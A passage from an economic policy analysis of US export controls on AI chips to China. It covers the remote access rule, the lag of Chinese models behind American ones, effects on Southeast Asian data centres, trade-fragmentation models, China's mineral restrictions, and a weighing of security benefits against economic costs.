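China would not immediately lose all the computing power that the rule affects. Providers abroad can stop renting chips to Chinese customers, but smuggled chips already in Chinese data centres would keep working even if officials intercepted later shipments. China could therefore lose at most the 24% from remote access at once. Its computing power would still grow, but more slowly. Under IFP's forecast, China would have 6 million H100-equivalents in 2027, 30% more than in 2026, even if the rule ended all remote access and nothing replaced it. If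 the rule ended half of remote access, China would have 7.4 million.

The total used to calculate these percentages is uncertain too. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated it at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Institute for Progress campaigns for tighter chip controls, which gives it a reason to emphasise how much China depends on American chips.

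*Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates how long the rule would delay China. It estimates that remote access provides about a fifth of China's computing power but a third of what is suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips are concentrated in large clusters. For every 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops, China would reach a given level of advanced computing power a little over a month later by the end of 2028. The six months in the title therefore correspond to stopping roughly half of the rented computing power.

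The rule's effect depends heavily on how officials interpret the exemption for recommender systems. Most of the rented chips are in Johor, Malaysia, where the operator of the two largest sites gets 69% of its revenue from one company, probably TikTok's owner ByteDance. ByteDance runs a very large recommender system, so a broad interpretation could exempt much of this capacity. The rule also does not yet cover Chinese firms that rent chips in the United States, though ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this. The estimate is for computing power, and Chinese models may fall behind by less than that.

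### Slower models in November 2026

Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, told investors on 18 November that developing new models was temporarily taking longer. Earlier that month, Oracle had cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns. That is a likelier cause than the remote access rule, which took effect the day after Lau spoke and gave existing providers until February.

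Smaller developers seem to be slowing down as well. Z.AI has not yet released its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, may go from releasing a new generation every six months to every twelve months or more, which could delay Kimi K4 until mid-2027. These reports appeared eight days after the rule took effect. Developers may well be planning for the loss of rented chips, but distillation has also become harder. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that American companies have become better at blocking it and that DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with this, though several Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. It is therefore unclear from the delays alone how much of the slowdown comes from the chip rules.

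The gap between Chinese and American models has been fairly steady since 2023. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI's comparison of Z.AI's GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 puts the gap at 6 to 7 months. On another index, from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model scores 47 and the best American one 65, but a recent change in the tests lowered the Chinese scores slightly. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could grow to 9 months.

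In April, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that export controls alone would largely fail to slow Chinese AI. The steady delay in Chinese models through four years of controls does not establish this, because those models might have been closer to the American ones, or ahead of them, if China could have bought as many Nvidia chips as it wanted. Epoch AI thinks the capability gap has changed little because the gap in computing power has changed little. If so, a rule that widens the computing gap should delay Chinese models further.

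### What users elsewhere gain and lose

Efficient methods are valuable to people outside China, especially when developers publish them. Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers concentrate on getting more out of limited computing power and reducing the cost of running models. BOFIT (2026), from a Bank of Finland research institute, says they have sometimes accepted less accuracy in return for speed and lower cost. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes growing adoption of efficient open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

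A small gain in efficiency can free a lot of computing power if everyone can use it. Suppose the world's data centres have 20 million H100-equivalents and a published method does the same work with 5% less computing power. The method would free 1 million of them, as much as IFP thinks China was renting abroad before the rule.

The controls only partly explain such methods. Chan and BOFIT both name scarce finance as a second reason for the focus on efficiency. American developers also want to save computing power, since they pay for it and often cannot get enough. Epoch AI notes that some of the most important advances, including scaling laws (which predict how models improve with more computing power) and reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of chips. With more chips, Chinese researchers would have had less reason to save computing power but could have tested more ideas.

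The chip controls also don't explain why the models are open. Epoch AI says several Chinese developers released open models after DeepSeek released R1 openly, and Baidu cited DeepSeek's example when it abandoned its closed approach. Competition among Chinese developers could have led them to release open models even without a chip shortage.

A shortage of computing power in China also delays free models for everyone else, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's index. If Moonshot and Z.AI take twice as long to develop each generation, a start-up in Brazil or Germany that runs their models will have to wait longer or pay for a closed American model.

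Slower releases would also weaken price competition, because cheap open models make it harder for other companies to keep the savings from better chips and algorithms as profit. A Chinese analyst in Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* claims that models such as DeepSeek's have cut the price developers pay to use AI models worldwide by about 90%. That gives Chinese companies too much credit, since better chips and algorithms were reducing costs everywhere.

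### Southeast Asia and Brazil

The November rule affects some countries it does not target. According to a Financial Times report carried in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, Nvidia has told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. A source in Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) said the halt would last only until the government explains how companies can get licences. A cloud executive told the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply, even though the countdown to the 90-day deadline had already begun.

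Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, but this is a poor measure of the sales at risk because it includes some business from Taiwan and China. The damage is clearer in the case of Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. Some of Aolani's bankers have stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million, and ByteDance may drop the deal.

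The earlier controls helped bring Southeast Asia a boom in data-centre investment, some of which the region stands to lose under the new rule. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips for use at home, so they rented them abroad, and investors put billions of dollars into data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. By ChinaTalk's count, sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without a decision. Those chips would have cost about $30 billion, at about $27,000 each. Without any controls, Chinese companies would probably have built much of this capacity in China.

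Thailand has more than 60 working data centres, and companies are building about 30 more, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. In May, Thailand's investment board approved three projects worth 913 billion baht. Kirida Bhaopichitr, the vice-minister for commerce, warned that developers who cannot get American approval for chips may be unable to finish new projects, though the US export rule might affect existing services less. Singapore plans to negotiate trusted access for its companies. Malaysia's trade minister said companies that want to stay in the market must follow the American rules.

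Local users may benefit at first, as open-market buyers did from the ban in the earlier example of full factories. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that Asian data centres now have spare computing power to rent. Local companies could use the capacity Chinese tenants leave behind, probably at lower prices. In the longer term, local users will fare less well, because investors who have lost their largest customers will build less. American-owned operators also appear to be exempt from the halt, so more local users may rent from American cloud companies.

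Brazil is on the same licensing list, but the reported halt does not cover it. Its buyers still face the paperwork and uncertainty of applying for a licence. They are less exposed to losing Chinese tenants, because IFP expected about 75% of China's overseas computing power to be in Southeast Asia by the end of 2026.

### The cost of slower adoption

None of these estimates includes the value of the productivity that companies lose when they adopt AI later. Global Times mentions a projection that AI will add more than 11 trillion yuan, or $1.64 trillion, to China's economic output by 2035. If that contribution grew evenly from zero in 2025, it would rise by $164 billion a year. A six-month delay would then reduce it by about $82 billion in each later year, which is 5% of the 2035 total.

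This estimate is probably too high, even if the projection is right. The six-month delay is in the most advanced computing power, and most companies can adopt AI with existing models. They need enough capacity to run those models, and IDC expected China's AI computing power to grow by 87.9% in 2026. The loss would be larger if a shortage of chips for serving users forced Chinese companies to ration AI or raise its price.

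China also loses more than the world does as long as other buyers are waiting for the same chips. Amazon, for example, expects to have too little computing power for its customers in 2026 and 2027, according to 80,000 Hours. The spare capacity in Southeast Asia is different, because a rented chip that loses its customer sits idle until someone else uses it.

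## Retaliation, duplicated supply chains and world growth

Export controls can cause losses that no single firm records. Two countries may each pay to develop the same technology, ideas may stop spreading between countries, and a country that faces controls may retaliate by making raw materials scarce for everyone. Economists have estimated some of these costs with models of the world economy, and their largest estimates are several per cent of world output. These models come closest to testing Nvidia's claim that controls threaten growth "worldwide", although none simulates a ban on AI chips.

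### Paying for the same design twice

Suppose buyers worldwide want a million of the chips that McKinsey estimated cost $540 million to design. The design cost is then $540 per chip. If the world splits into two equal markets that no longer trade, each needs its own $540 million design and spreads that cost over only 500,000 chips, or $1,080 per chip. Buyers get the same number of chips but pay $540 million more in total.

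No firm would record that $540 million as a loss, because the second designer earns it back from customers who have no other supplier. It would appear in official statistics as extra research.

Splitting the market need not duplicate factories, because each factory has limited capacity. If the world needs ten factory modules at $5.4 billion each, two separate markets of equal size need five each, and the total stays at $54 billion. Duplication mainly affects costs that do not grow with output, such as designs, manufacturing methods and software. Controls cause only part of this duplication. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Huawei were already designing rival AI chips before the controls, and buyers gain from the competition. China's effort to reproduce ASML's extreme-ultraviolet scanners is a clearer case of duplicated spending, since ASML is the world's only supplier, but China wanted its own chipmaking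 equipment long before the controls.

Software could make such a split hard to undo. A developer who wants customers in both markets may have to write separate code for Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues (2021) warn that incompatible standards could lock in the losses from a technological split, though their estimates do not include this effect.

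### Scientific ideas that stop crossing borders

*Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (Esposito, 2026) uses chains of citations to trace ideas from papers funded by the US National Science Foundation, through later papers, to patents. The typical chain has three citations and takes eight years. American scientists write 83% of the papers at the start, and American inventors produce 62% of the patents at the end, but foreign scientists write 56% of the papers in between.

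Esposito then deletes citations that cross the US border and lets each broken chain reconnect by the shortest remaining route. Deleting half of these citations reduces the number of chains that reach an American patent by 11%. Research productivity, measured as completed chains per American paper along the way, falls by 9%. Deleting all of the cross-border citations reduces the number of chains that reach an American patent by 16% and productivity by 50%. The number of chains that end in foreign patents falls by 64%.

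Most of the 50% fall occurs because Esposito's productivity measure counts only American papers as inputs. Americans write 55% of the intermediate papers on chains that lead to American patents. With a closed border they would have to write all of them, which alone would lower the measure by about 45%. This is another form of duplicated effort, because Americans would have to do research that foreigners now do for them.

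AI chip controls can slow the spread of ideas by breaking up research partnerships, as happened when Chinese firms on the Entity List lost American co-inventors. But the controls do not stop anyone from reading scientific papers, so they are far less severe than deleting every citation that crosses the border.

### Learning from imported inputs

Trade in goods can spread ideas too, because a firm that buys a better machine may learn how to build one. Góes and Bekkers (2022), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, include this learning in a model of the world economy with ten regions and six sectors. Firms buy each input from the cheapest supplier, at home or abroad, and better inputs help them improve faster. In a simplified version with one sector, a region gains new ideas in proportion to:

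sum over all supplying regions of s^(1−β) · T^β

Here s is the share of inputs that a region buys from each supplier, including itself, and T is the supplier's level of technology. The parameter β, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly ideas spread, and Góes and Bekkers set it to 0.44.

Suppose a poor region has a technology level of 1 and a rich one has a level of 10. Each buys 80% of its inputs at home and 20% from the other. The poor region's sum is 0.88 from its own inputs plus 1.12 from the rich region's, or 2.00. If trade stops, it buys everything at home and its sum falls to 1, so it gains new ideas half as fast. The rich region's sum falls only 3%, from 2.84 to 2.75.

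In their main scenario, Góes and Bekkers split the world into a Western bloc around the United States and an Eastern bloc around China, based on how governments vote at the United Nations. Europe, Japan and South Korea fall in the Western bloc, and India and Russia in the Eastern one. They then raise the cost of trade between the blocs until 98% of that trade stops. By 2040, real incomes in the Western regions are 1% to 8% lower than they would otherwise have been, and those in the Eastern regions are 8% to 12% lower. Their summary, in the same book as Plummer's *Estimating the costs of geoeconomic fragmentation to the global economy*, puts the loss for the world at about 5%.

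Most of the loss in the poorer regions depends on the assumption that ideas spread through trade. Without that assumption, India would lose only 1% to 2% of its income. Slower learning adds another 7 to 10 percentage points. Technology in the Western regions is hardly affected, so nearly all of their losses come from giving up cheaper imports.

Góes and Bekkers set β at 0.44 because that value best reproduced economic growth from 2004 to 2019. With no learning from trade, their model produces average growth of 2.2% a year across the regions, compared with an actual 3.6%. Setting β at 0.44 closes this gap entirely through learning from imported inputs. Better schools or domestic reforms probably explain part of it, in which case the model exaggerates the damage from a split. But the model also assumes that a firm's cost per unit does not depend on how much it makes, so it leaves out duplicated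 fixed costs, which makes the damage look smaller.

A seller can also lose if its customers learn to compete with it. In *International Cooperation in an Age of Technological Competition*, Garcia-Macia and Goyal (2021) argue that banning exports can be the best policy for a technological leader, because the ban may stop a challenger from catching up and taking over the world market. However, the ban also risks large losses for the world as a whole.

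### Trade, misallocation and lost knowledge

Cerdeiro and colleagues simulate a narrower split, in two groups of high-tech industries: electronics and machinery, and transport equipment. They add up three kinds of loss. Firms that lose foreign customers invest less and hire fewer people. Countries move workers and capital into making goods they used to import more cheaply, which economists call misallocation. Productivity also grows more slowly because countries learn less from research done abroad.

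The scenarios differ in who separates from whom, and in whether other countries can keep trading with both sides or must join their larger trading partner. These are the long-run changes in output from misallocation alone:

| Who separates | Must others choose a side? | United States | China | Germany | South Korea | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | No | −0.4% | −0.6% | 0.0% | +0.1% | +0.4% |
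| United States and China | Yes | −0.7% | −1.4% | −3.3% | −2.0% | −1.5% |
| OECD countries and China | No | −0.3% | −2.8% | −0.9% | −2.9% | +4.4% |
| OECD countries and China | Yes | −0.3% | −3.9% | −0.5% | −3.0% | −0.5% |

Cerdeiro and colleagues estimate that lost trade alone would reduce US output by roughly half a per cent or more. When they add the other two kinds of loss, the damage can reach about 5% of output in many economies. China usually loses the most.

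When the United States and China separate and other countries must choose a side, slower learning from foreign research is the largest of the three losses for the United States. Cerdeiro and colleagues estimate that foreign research added 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the leading economies between 2000 and 2013. Their simulations stop all of this learning between separated countries for eight years, then restore it over the next three. If a country loses 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year for eight years, its productivity is permanently about 0.8% lower.

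This is a harsh assumption, because engineers can learn from foreign patents and papers even when they cannot buy the products. The estimate also depends on how much other countries benefit from China's research. China's reported research spending implied implausibly large benefits, so Cerdeiro and colleagues scaled the spending figure down to match the number of Chinese inventions with patent applications in more than one country.

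Malaysia's results depend on whether it has to choose a side. When the OECD countries separate from China, Malaysia gains 4.4% if it can trade with both and loses 0.5% if it cannot. Most countries have not faced such a clear choice. *Playing with blocs* (Bonadio, Huo and colleagues, 2024) groups countries by whether their costs of trading with the United States and China rose or fell between 2015 and 2023. About a quarter moved into an American bloc and a quarter into a Chinese one, while half joined neither.

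*Understanding Trade Fragmentation* (Airaudo, de Soyres and colleagues, 2025), a US Federal Reserve note, finds that China now buys less from advanced economies relative to its output, while several of them buy more from China. It also finds that political distance between countries reduces trade in high-tech goods more than in simpler ones. An earlier study by some of the same economists had found the opposite because it sorted countries into two blocs and looked for a single break in 2022. The simulations use similar blocs, which is a reason to treat their results for individual countries with caution.

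### Technology that moves with foreign investment

*Impact of Technological Decoupling between the United States and China on Trade* (Jinji and Ozawa, 2024) models the transfer of technology through foreign investment, using 2016 data for 89 countries. In the model, one sector makes intermediate goods with physical capital and technology, some of it from abroad, and another turns them into final products. A country can use the same technology at home and in many other countries at once, and earns income from its use abroad.

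Their main scenarios raise the cost of exporting the affected goods by 20%, which cuts that trade by roughly 60%, and reduce access to foreign technology by 80%. The table shows the long-run effect on welfare:

| Restriction | United States | China | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology transfer between the United States and China | −0.33% | −0.13% | −0.07% |
| Trade between the United States and China | −0.08% | −0.27% | −0.04% |
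| Both of these | −0.41% | −0.41% | −0.11% |
| American exports to all countries | −0.61% | +0.01% | −0.13% |
| Chinese exports to all countries | +0.02% | −1.40% | −0.27% |
| Both countries' exports to all countries, and Chinese technology transfer | −0.99% | −1.49% | −0.80% |

American restrictions on exports to every country cost the United States 0.61% and leave China no worse off. The United States loses customers everywhere, while China can buy elsewhere or make more at home. The abandoned Diffusion Rule covered far fewer products and exempted close allies.

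The technology results are less convincing than the trade results. Jinji and Ozawa use a country's foreign investment payments, relative to its capital stock, to estimate how much it relies on technology. By this measure, technology matters ten times as much to American production as to Chinese, which helps explain why the United States loses more when technology transfer stops. But a Chinese factory that depends on an ASML scanner buys it as a machine, so the measure misses that dependence.

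The formula for combining technology from different countries causes another problem. It multiplies them together:

M = F₁^η₁ · F₂^η₂ · F₃^η₃ · …

M is the technology a country can use, each F is the amount it gets from one source, and each η is that source's weight, which is the same for every user. An 80% cut in Chinese technology therefore reduces M by the same percentage in every country, however little Chinese technology it uses. Ireland gets 0.05% of its incoming foreign investment from China, yet it loses 5.7% when China restricts technology transfer. Jinji and Ozawa attribute such losses to heavy reliance on technology in general, but a loss this large from such a small source is hard to believe. Restrictions on Chinese technology account for about half of the 0.80% world loss in the widest scenario.

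### Why the losses cannot simply be scaled down

All of these scenarios are much broader than a ban on selected AI chips. Góes and Bekkers model a halt to nearly all trade between two halves of the world. Cerdeiro and colleagues model a halt to trade in cars and aircraft as well as electronics. In a summary published with Plummer's chapter, they call their assumption extreme but useful for setting bounds on the losses. Jinji and Ozawa model restrictions on goods, including medicines and ships, that make up 43% of trade among the countries they study.

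World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so a 5% loss would exceed $5 trillion, over six times what the world spent on all chips in 2025. Even Jinji and Ozawa's 0.11% would be more than $110 billion, twice the value of the H200s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered for 2026.

Plummer cites a review that found estimated losses from 0.2% to 7% of output, and up to 12% with technological decoupling. The estimates vary mainly because the studies assumed barriers of different sizes and types. Multiplying one of these estimates by the share of trade that a chip ban covers could therefore give a figure that is far too high or too low.

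Suppose a country imports 100 machines, each worth more to its buyer than the best domestic alternative, by amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100. Losing all 100 costs the buyers $5,000. If a small tariff stops only the ten machines that are easiest to replace, losing them costs the buyers about $50, far less than the $500 that would be a tenth of the full loss. Losing the ten that are hardest to replace to a ban costs them about $950. AI chip controls are more like this ban, because they target the products that are hardest to replace.

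Esposito's simulation has the same problem. Completely closing the border halves American research productivity, but deleting half of the citations reduces it by only 9%, compared with 25% if the effect were proportional. Deleting a tenth of the citations slightly increases the number of citation chains that reach American patents, because some chains that would have ended abroad lead to the United States instead.

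Góes and Bekkers also modelled a split in electronic equipment alone. Incomes fell by 0.4% to 1.9%, apparently in the Eastern regions, since they compare this with losses of 8% to 12% when all trade stops. This is closer to the chip controls but much too broad, because it covers nearly all trade in electronics between the blocs. It also leaves out the present shortage, in which other customers would buy most of the chips that China cannot.

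### China's limits on minerals and AI

The simulations include few countermeasures against particular products, but China has already taken several. Airaudo and colleagues list licensing requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, announced in July 2023, and export permits for certain graphite products in October 2023. China added limits on antimony in September 2024 and announced tighter restrictions on certain rare earths and related technologies in October 2025. It has more than 90% of the world's capacity for processing rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and other products.

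Some of these measures look like responses to American chip controls. The graphite rule, for example, came in the same month that BIS tightened its limits on AI chips. But China cited national security for the 2025 restrictions, and the two countries were also in a tariff dispute, so it would be wrong to count the whole cost of China's mineral limits as a cost of the chip controls.

A shortage of a cheap mineral can cause great damage. Suppose a manufacturer sells a machine for $1,000 that contains $2 worth of a rare earth. If the price of the metal triples, the machine costs only $4 more to make. If deliveries stop and nothing can replace the metal, the manufacturer loses the whole $1,000 sale, while the Chinese supplier loses a $2 sale. Slow or refused licences can therefore do much more harm than higher prices. Manufacturers can protect themselves cheaply by stockpiling the metal, since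 enough for 1,000 machines costs only $2,000.

Jinji and Ozawa's model does not capture this danger. In their simulation, China loses 1.40% from its own export controls and the United States is unharmed, because the model assumes that buyers can switch fairly easily between goods from different countries. That may be true of many machines and vehicles, but not of a metal that almost no country besides China processes.

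China may also restrict AI exports. On 16 October 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

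ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* notes that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. A start-up in Brazil or Germany could keep running a published Chinese model. A Chinese company installing an unpublished model in a foreign data centre might need its own government's permission as well as the American licence for the chips.

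### Research prompted by scarcity

Scarcity can also lead other countries to innovate. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues found in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025) that after China cut its export quotas for rare earth metals in 2010, innovation and exports rose outside China in the industries that used the metals most intensively. These industries grew partly because they learned to get more out of the metals.

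Flynn, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Foreign Political Risk and Technological Change*, find a similar response across many industries. They combined an index of each country's political risk, such as internal conflict and expropriation, with data on where American industries bought their imports in an earlier period. When risk rose in an industry's supplier countries, American patenting in that industry increased, including highly cited patents. Most of the increase came from private inventors. Patenting rose only after the risk did, which makes it less likely that the industry was already following a different trend.

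Patents that mention a mineral also increased when political risk rose in the countries that hold its deposits, and the effect was larger over longer periods. In a worldwide sample, risk in non-allied countries had a much stronger effect than risk in allied ones. Governments also put up more trade barriers when risk rose in a non-allied country. The findings are therefore relevant to China and the United States, although the study measures political risk in general rather than the effect of export controls.

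These results do not establish that scarcity raises total innovation. Flynn and colleagues compare more exposed industries with less exposed ones, and researchers may have moved from the less exposed industries to the more exposed ones. More firms began to patent in the exposed industries, so the change was not limited to existing innovators, but those firms may have given up other work.

The response also depends on a strong research base. In the worldwide sample, it came largely from markets that already innovated a great deal. When political risk rose in a country, it lost more exports in industries that had sold to these markets, because customers there learned to do without its goods. China could lose buyers for its minerals this way, just as American chip makers could lose Chinese customers. Countries with little research of their own are less able to invent a way around a shortage,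 so they are more likely to pay the higher price or go without.

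## The security benefit weighed against the cost

Supporters can accept most of these losses and still favour the controls if the added security is worth more. In its official statements, the government explains why it wants that security but does not put a figure on it, so any comparison has to start from those reasons.

### The argument for controls

Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, gave the best-known version of the security argument three weeks before the first AI chip controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had long been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He also said that controls could be a "strategic asset" that imposes costs on adversaries and weakens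 their armed forces over time.

Other statements describe a more limited aim. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted to restrict China's access to technologies that would modernise its military. BIS (2026) presented the November remote access rule as a way to protect sensitive technology while promoting American computing abroad for legitimate commercial purposes. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, went further and said the rule would help protect America's lead in the AI race.

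A ban on military buyers and their suppliers might be enough to keep chips from an army. Keeping a national lead in AI means also restricting ordinary companies such as Tencent and ByteDance, which costs far more in lost sales.

The security case for the broader controls rests on four premises:

1. Advanced computing power gives a country military, intelligence or dangerous AI capabilities.
2. Controls reduce the computing power that a rival can get.
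3. The resulting lead lasts long enough to matter.
4. Chip sellers do not bear the cost of the risk, so without controls they would sell too much.

If any of the first three is false, the controls bring little security. If the fourth is false, sellers would hold back without being told to.

### Whether AI chips make armies stronger

Most weapons do not contain AI chips. Sullivan said that sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He meant this as evidence that controls hurt their target, but it also shows that an army can keep fighting with ordinary chips, which the AI chip controls do not restrict.

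*Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) scores thousands of products by how much of their sales ends up with the armed forces, directly or inside other products, and by how hard they are to replace. Semiconductors on the European Union's list of critical battlefield goods scored 74%, well below radio electronics at 95%. Alekseev and Lin note that armies can substitute civilian chips and stockpile them easily.

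An army can also take the first chips that arrive. If it needs 5,000 and controls cut the country's supply from 100,000 to 50,000, the army can still have all 5,000, and civilian users bear the whole cut.

Supporters can reply that AI chips matter because they are used to train models, which may help an army search satellite images or find flaws in an enemy's software. Alekseev and Lin accept that Nvidia's chips may be a chokepoint for innovation even if they are not one for making weapons. Training the best models also takes far more chips than a small military reserve would hold. This reply is persuasive, but it means the security benefit depends on a lead in AI as a whole. Restricting AI processors would do little to keep chips out of weapons.

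### Leaks and substitutes

Controls on the Soviet Union are the usual precedent. In the 1980s, imported machine tools let the Soviet navy make quieter propellers for its nuclear submarines. CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures* argues that the United States responded by tightening its controls on machine tools, which drove American toolmakers out of business and left the country dependent on foreign suppliers. American toolmakers also faced Japanese competition and other problems in that decade, so CEPA probably blames the controls for too much. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws lessons from CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their Cold War controls, and argues that effective controls on China are even harder to design.

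Restricted chips have also reached Chinese users in large numbers. The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled and rented chips together made up close to half of China's AI computing power. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

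But a control can reduce supply even when many chips get around it. In Alekseev and Lin's simulations of American export taxes, smuggling through third countries more than halves the effect on China's military strength but doesn't eliminate it. Chinese developers still have far less computing power than their American competitors, which also suggests that the controls reduce supply. The premise therefore holds for now, although it will weaken if Huawei's suppliers meet their production targets.

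### What a few months are worth

The remote access rule might delay China's computing power by about six months, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) accepts that controls may bring a temporary advantage but argues that its value depends entirely on how it affects national security. It concludes that countries that race to develop AI without safeguards make themselves less safe, whoever is ahead.

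Whether a six-month lead in computing power matters depends on the capability. A new fighter aircraft takes many years to develop and build, so the lead would hardly change the balance of air power. It can matter more for software. If a new AI model can find serious flaws in the programs that run power stations, a country that has the model six months before its rival can fix its own programs first. The lead gives little protection if the country spends those months on something else.

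A temporary lead can also be useful if the country can renew it. If progress is steady, a developer that is always six months behind never catches up. The case for controls is weaker if they speed up the development of Chinese substitutes, because the United States would then be accepting a smaller lead later in exchange for a lead now. The evidence on induced innovation is mixed, so it is unclear whether controls on AI chips are more likely to sustain the lead or shrink it.

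The US government has not consistently sought the largest possible lead. The January 2026 rule let Chinese companies apply for the H200, which is now two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. This resembles the older approach that Sullivan had rejected. According to the Federal Register, the licence conditions focused partly on denying chips to the military. The rules against military buyers still applied, and each customer had to screen its own users so that barred organisations could not gain remote access.

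### Why a seller ignores the risk

Suppose Nvidia sells H200s to Chinese companies for $27,000 each, at a profit of $19,000, and each sale adds $6,750 to the expected cost to Americans of future conflict. Economists call this added cost an externality because Nvidia bears almost none of it, and so Nvidia has no commercial reason to take it into account.

The standard remedy is a tax equal to the harm, known as a Pigouvian tax. With a tax of $6,750, Nvidia would still sell the chip, and it should, because the profit exceeds the harm by $12,250. A ban would lose that gain. If the harm were $30,000, the tax would stop the sale, just as a ban would. So the externality justifies some intervention, but a ban only if the harm exceeds the profit.

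Alekseev and Lin derive the best export tax from a model in which two countries trade and also compete militarily. In their illustration, roughly 20 cents' worth of every dollar of American chips exported to China goes to the Chinese military, and 10 cents' worth returns to the United States inside imported electronics. A tax makes chips more expensive for the Chinese military but also makes those electronics more expensive for Americans, so the government has to weigh the two effects. The tax should be higher when military tension is high, and lower when China can easily replace the chips. If the government can choose only between free trade and a ban, it should choose the ban when the ideal tax is high enough.

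President Trump's 25% fee on H200 sales, which is $6,750 on a $27,000 chip, works much like such a tax. The January policy combined it with a limit on the number of chips, and *The Economics of Compute Export Controls* reports that the Council on Foreign Relations called the result "strategically incoherent and unenforceable". A tax and a limit can be consistent, since a government that is unsure of the harm may want both. But the government did not present the 25% as an estimate of the harm, so there is no reason to think it is the right rate.

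The main objection to this premise is that governments also misjudge the risk, or use it as an excuse. American law limits export controls to genuine national security concerns and specific foreign policy aims. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that the controls have nevertheless become part of a trade war, which endangers their credibility, and that China is building a control system of its own. Sullivan had promised a "high fence around a small yard", meaning strict limits on a few technologies, but the controls have since expanded to cover more. This is a good argument for narrower rules and closer supervision, but the externality would remain, because a company would still ignore the risk if the government did nothing.

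### Consumption plus a weight on leadership

The trade-off can be written as a simple equation:

W = C + λ·L

W is national welfare and C is consumption, the goods and services that people enjoy. L is the country's technological lead over its rival, and λ is the value the government places on each unit of that lead. Controls usually reduce C and, if they work, increase L. Whether they raise W then depends on λ.

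Suppose a government can set a control anywhere between no restriction (s = 0) and a full ban (s = 1). A full ban would lengthen its lead by six months and cost $20 billion in lost trade, and a partial control has a proportional share of both effects. The rival may retaliate, which would cost another $80 billion. The chance of retaliation is 0.5·s², so it is 12.5% for a control of half strength and 50% for a full ban. If each month of lead is worth λ billion dollars, the net benefit in billions is:

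6λ·s − 20·s − 40·s²

| Value of a month's lead | Best strength of control | Net benefit | Net benefit of a full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | None | $0 | −$60 billion |
| $5 billion | One-eighth | $0.6 billion | −$30 billion |
| $10 billion | One-half | $10 billion | $0 |
| $20 billion | Full ban | $60 billion | $60 billion |

With λ = 10, the government should stop at half strength, because any further restriction would cost more in lost trade and expected retaliation than it would add to the value of the lead. If the rival never retaliated, a full ban would be best at any λ above $3.3 billion. A government that ignores retaliation will therefore choose controls that are too strict.

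### Lam and Santacreu's model

*Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* (Lam and Santacreu, 2025) studies this trade-off with a model of economic growth in which firms license their technology abroad. When relations between two countries worsen, foreign licensees become more likely to break their contracts and use the technology without paying. The owner charges higher royalties to compensate, but fewer foreign firms then adopt the technology legally. The owner's reward for innovation depends on both the royalty and the number of licensees.

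In the October 2025 version of their paper, Lam and Santacreu found no reason for export controls if the government cares only about consumption. If it also values national security, which they measure as relative technological leadership, controls can increase welfare even though they make the economy less efficient. If the chance of Chinese retaliation rises as the controls tighten, the best policy is between free trade and a full ban.

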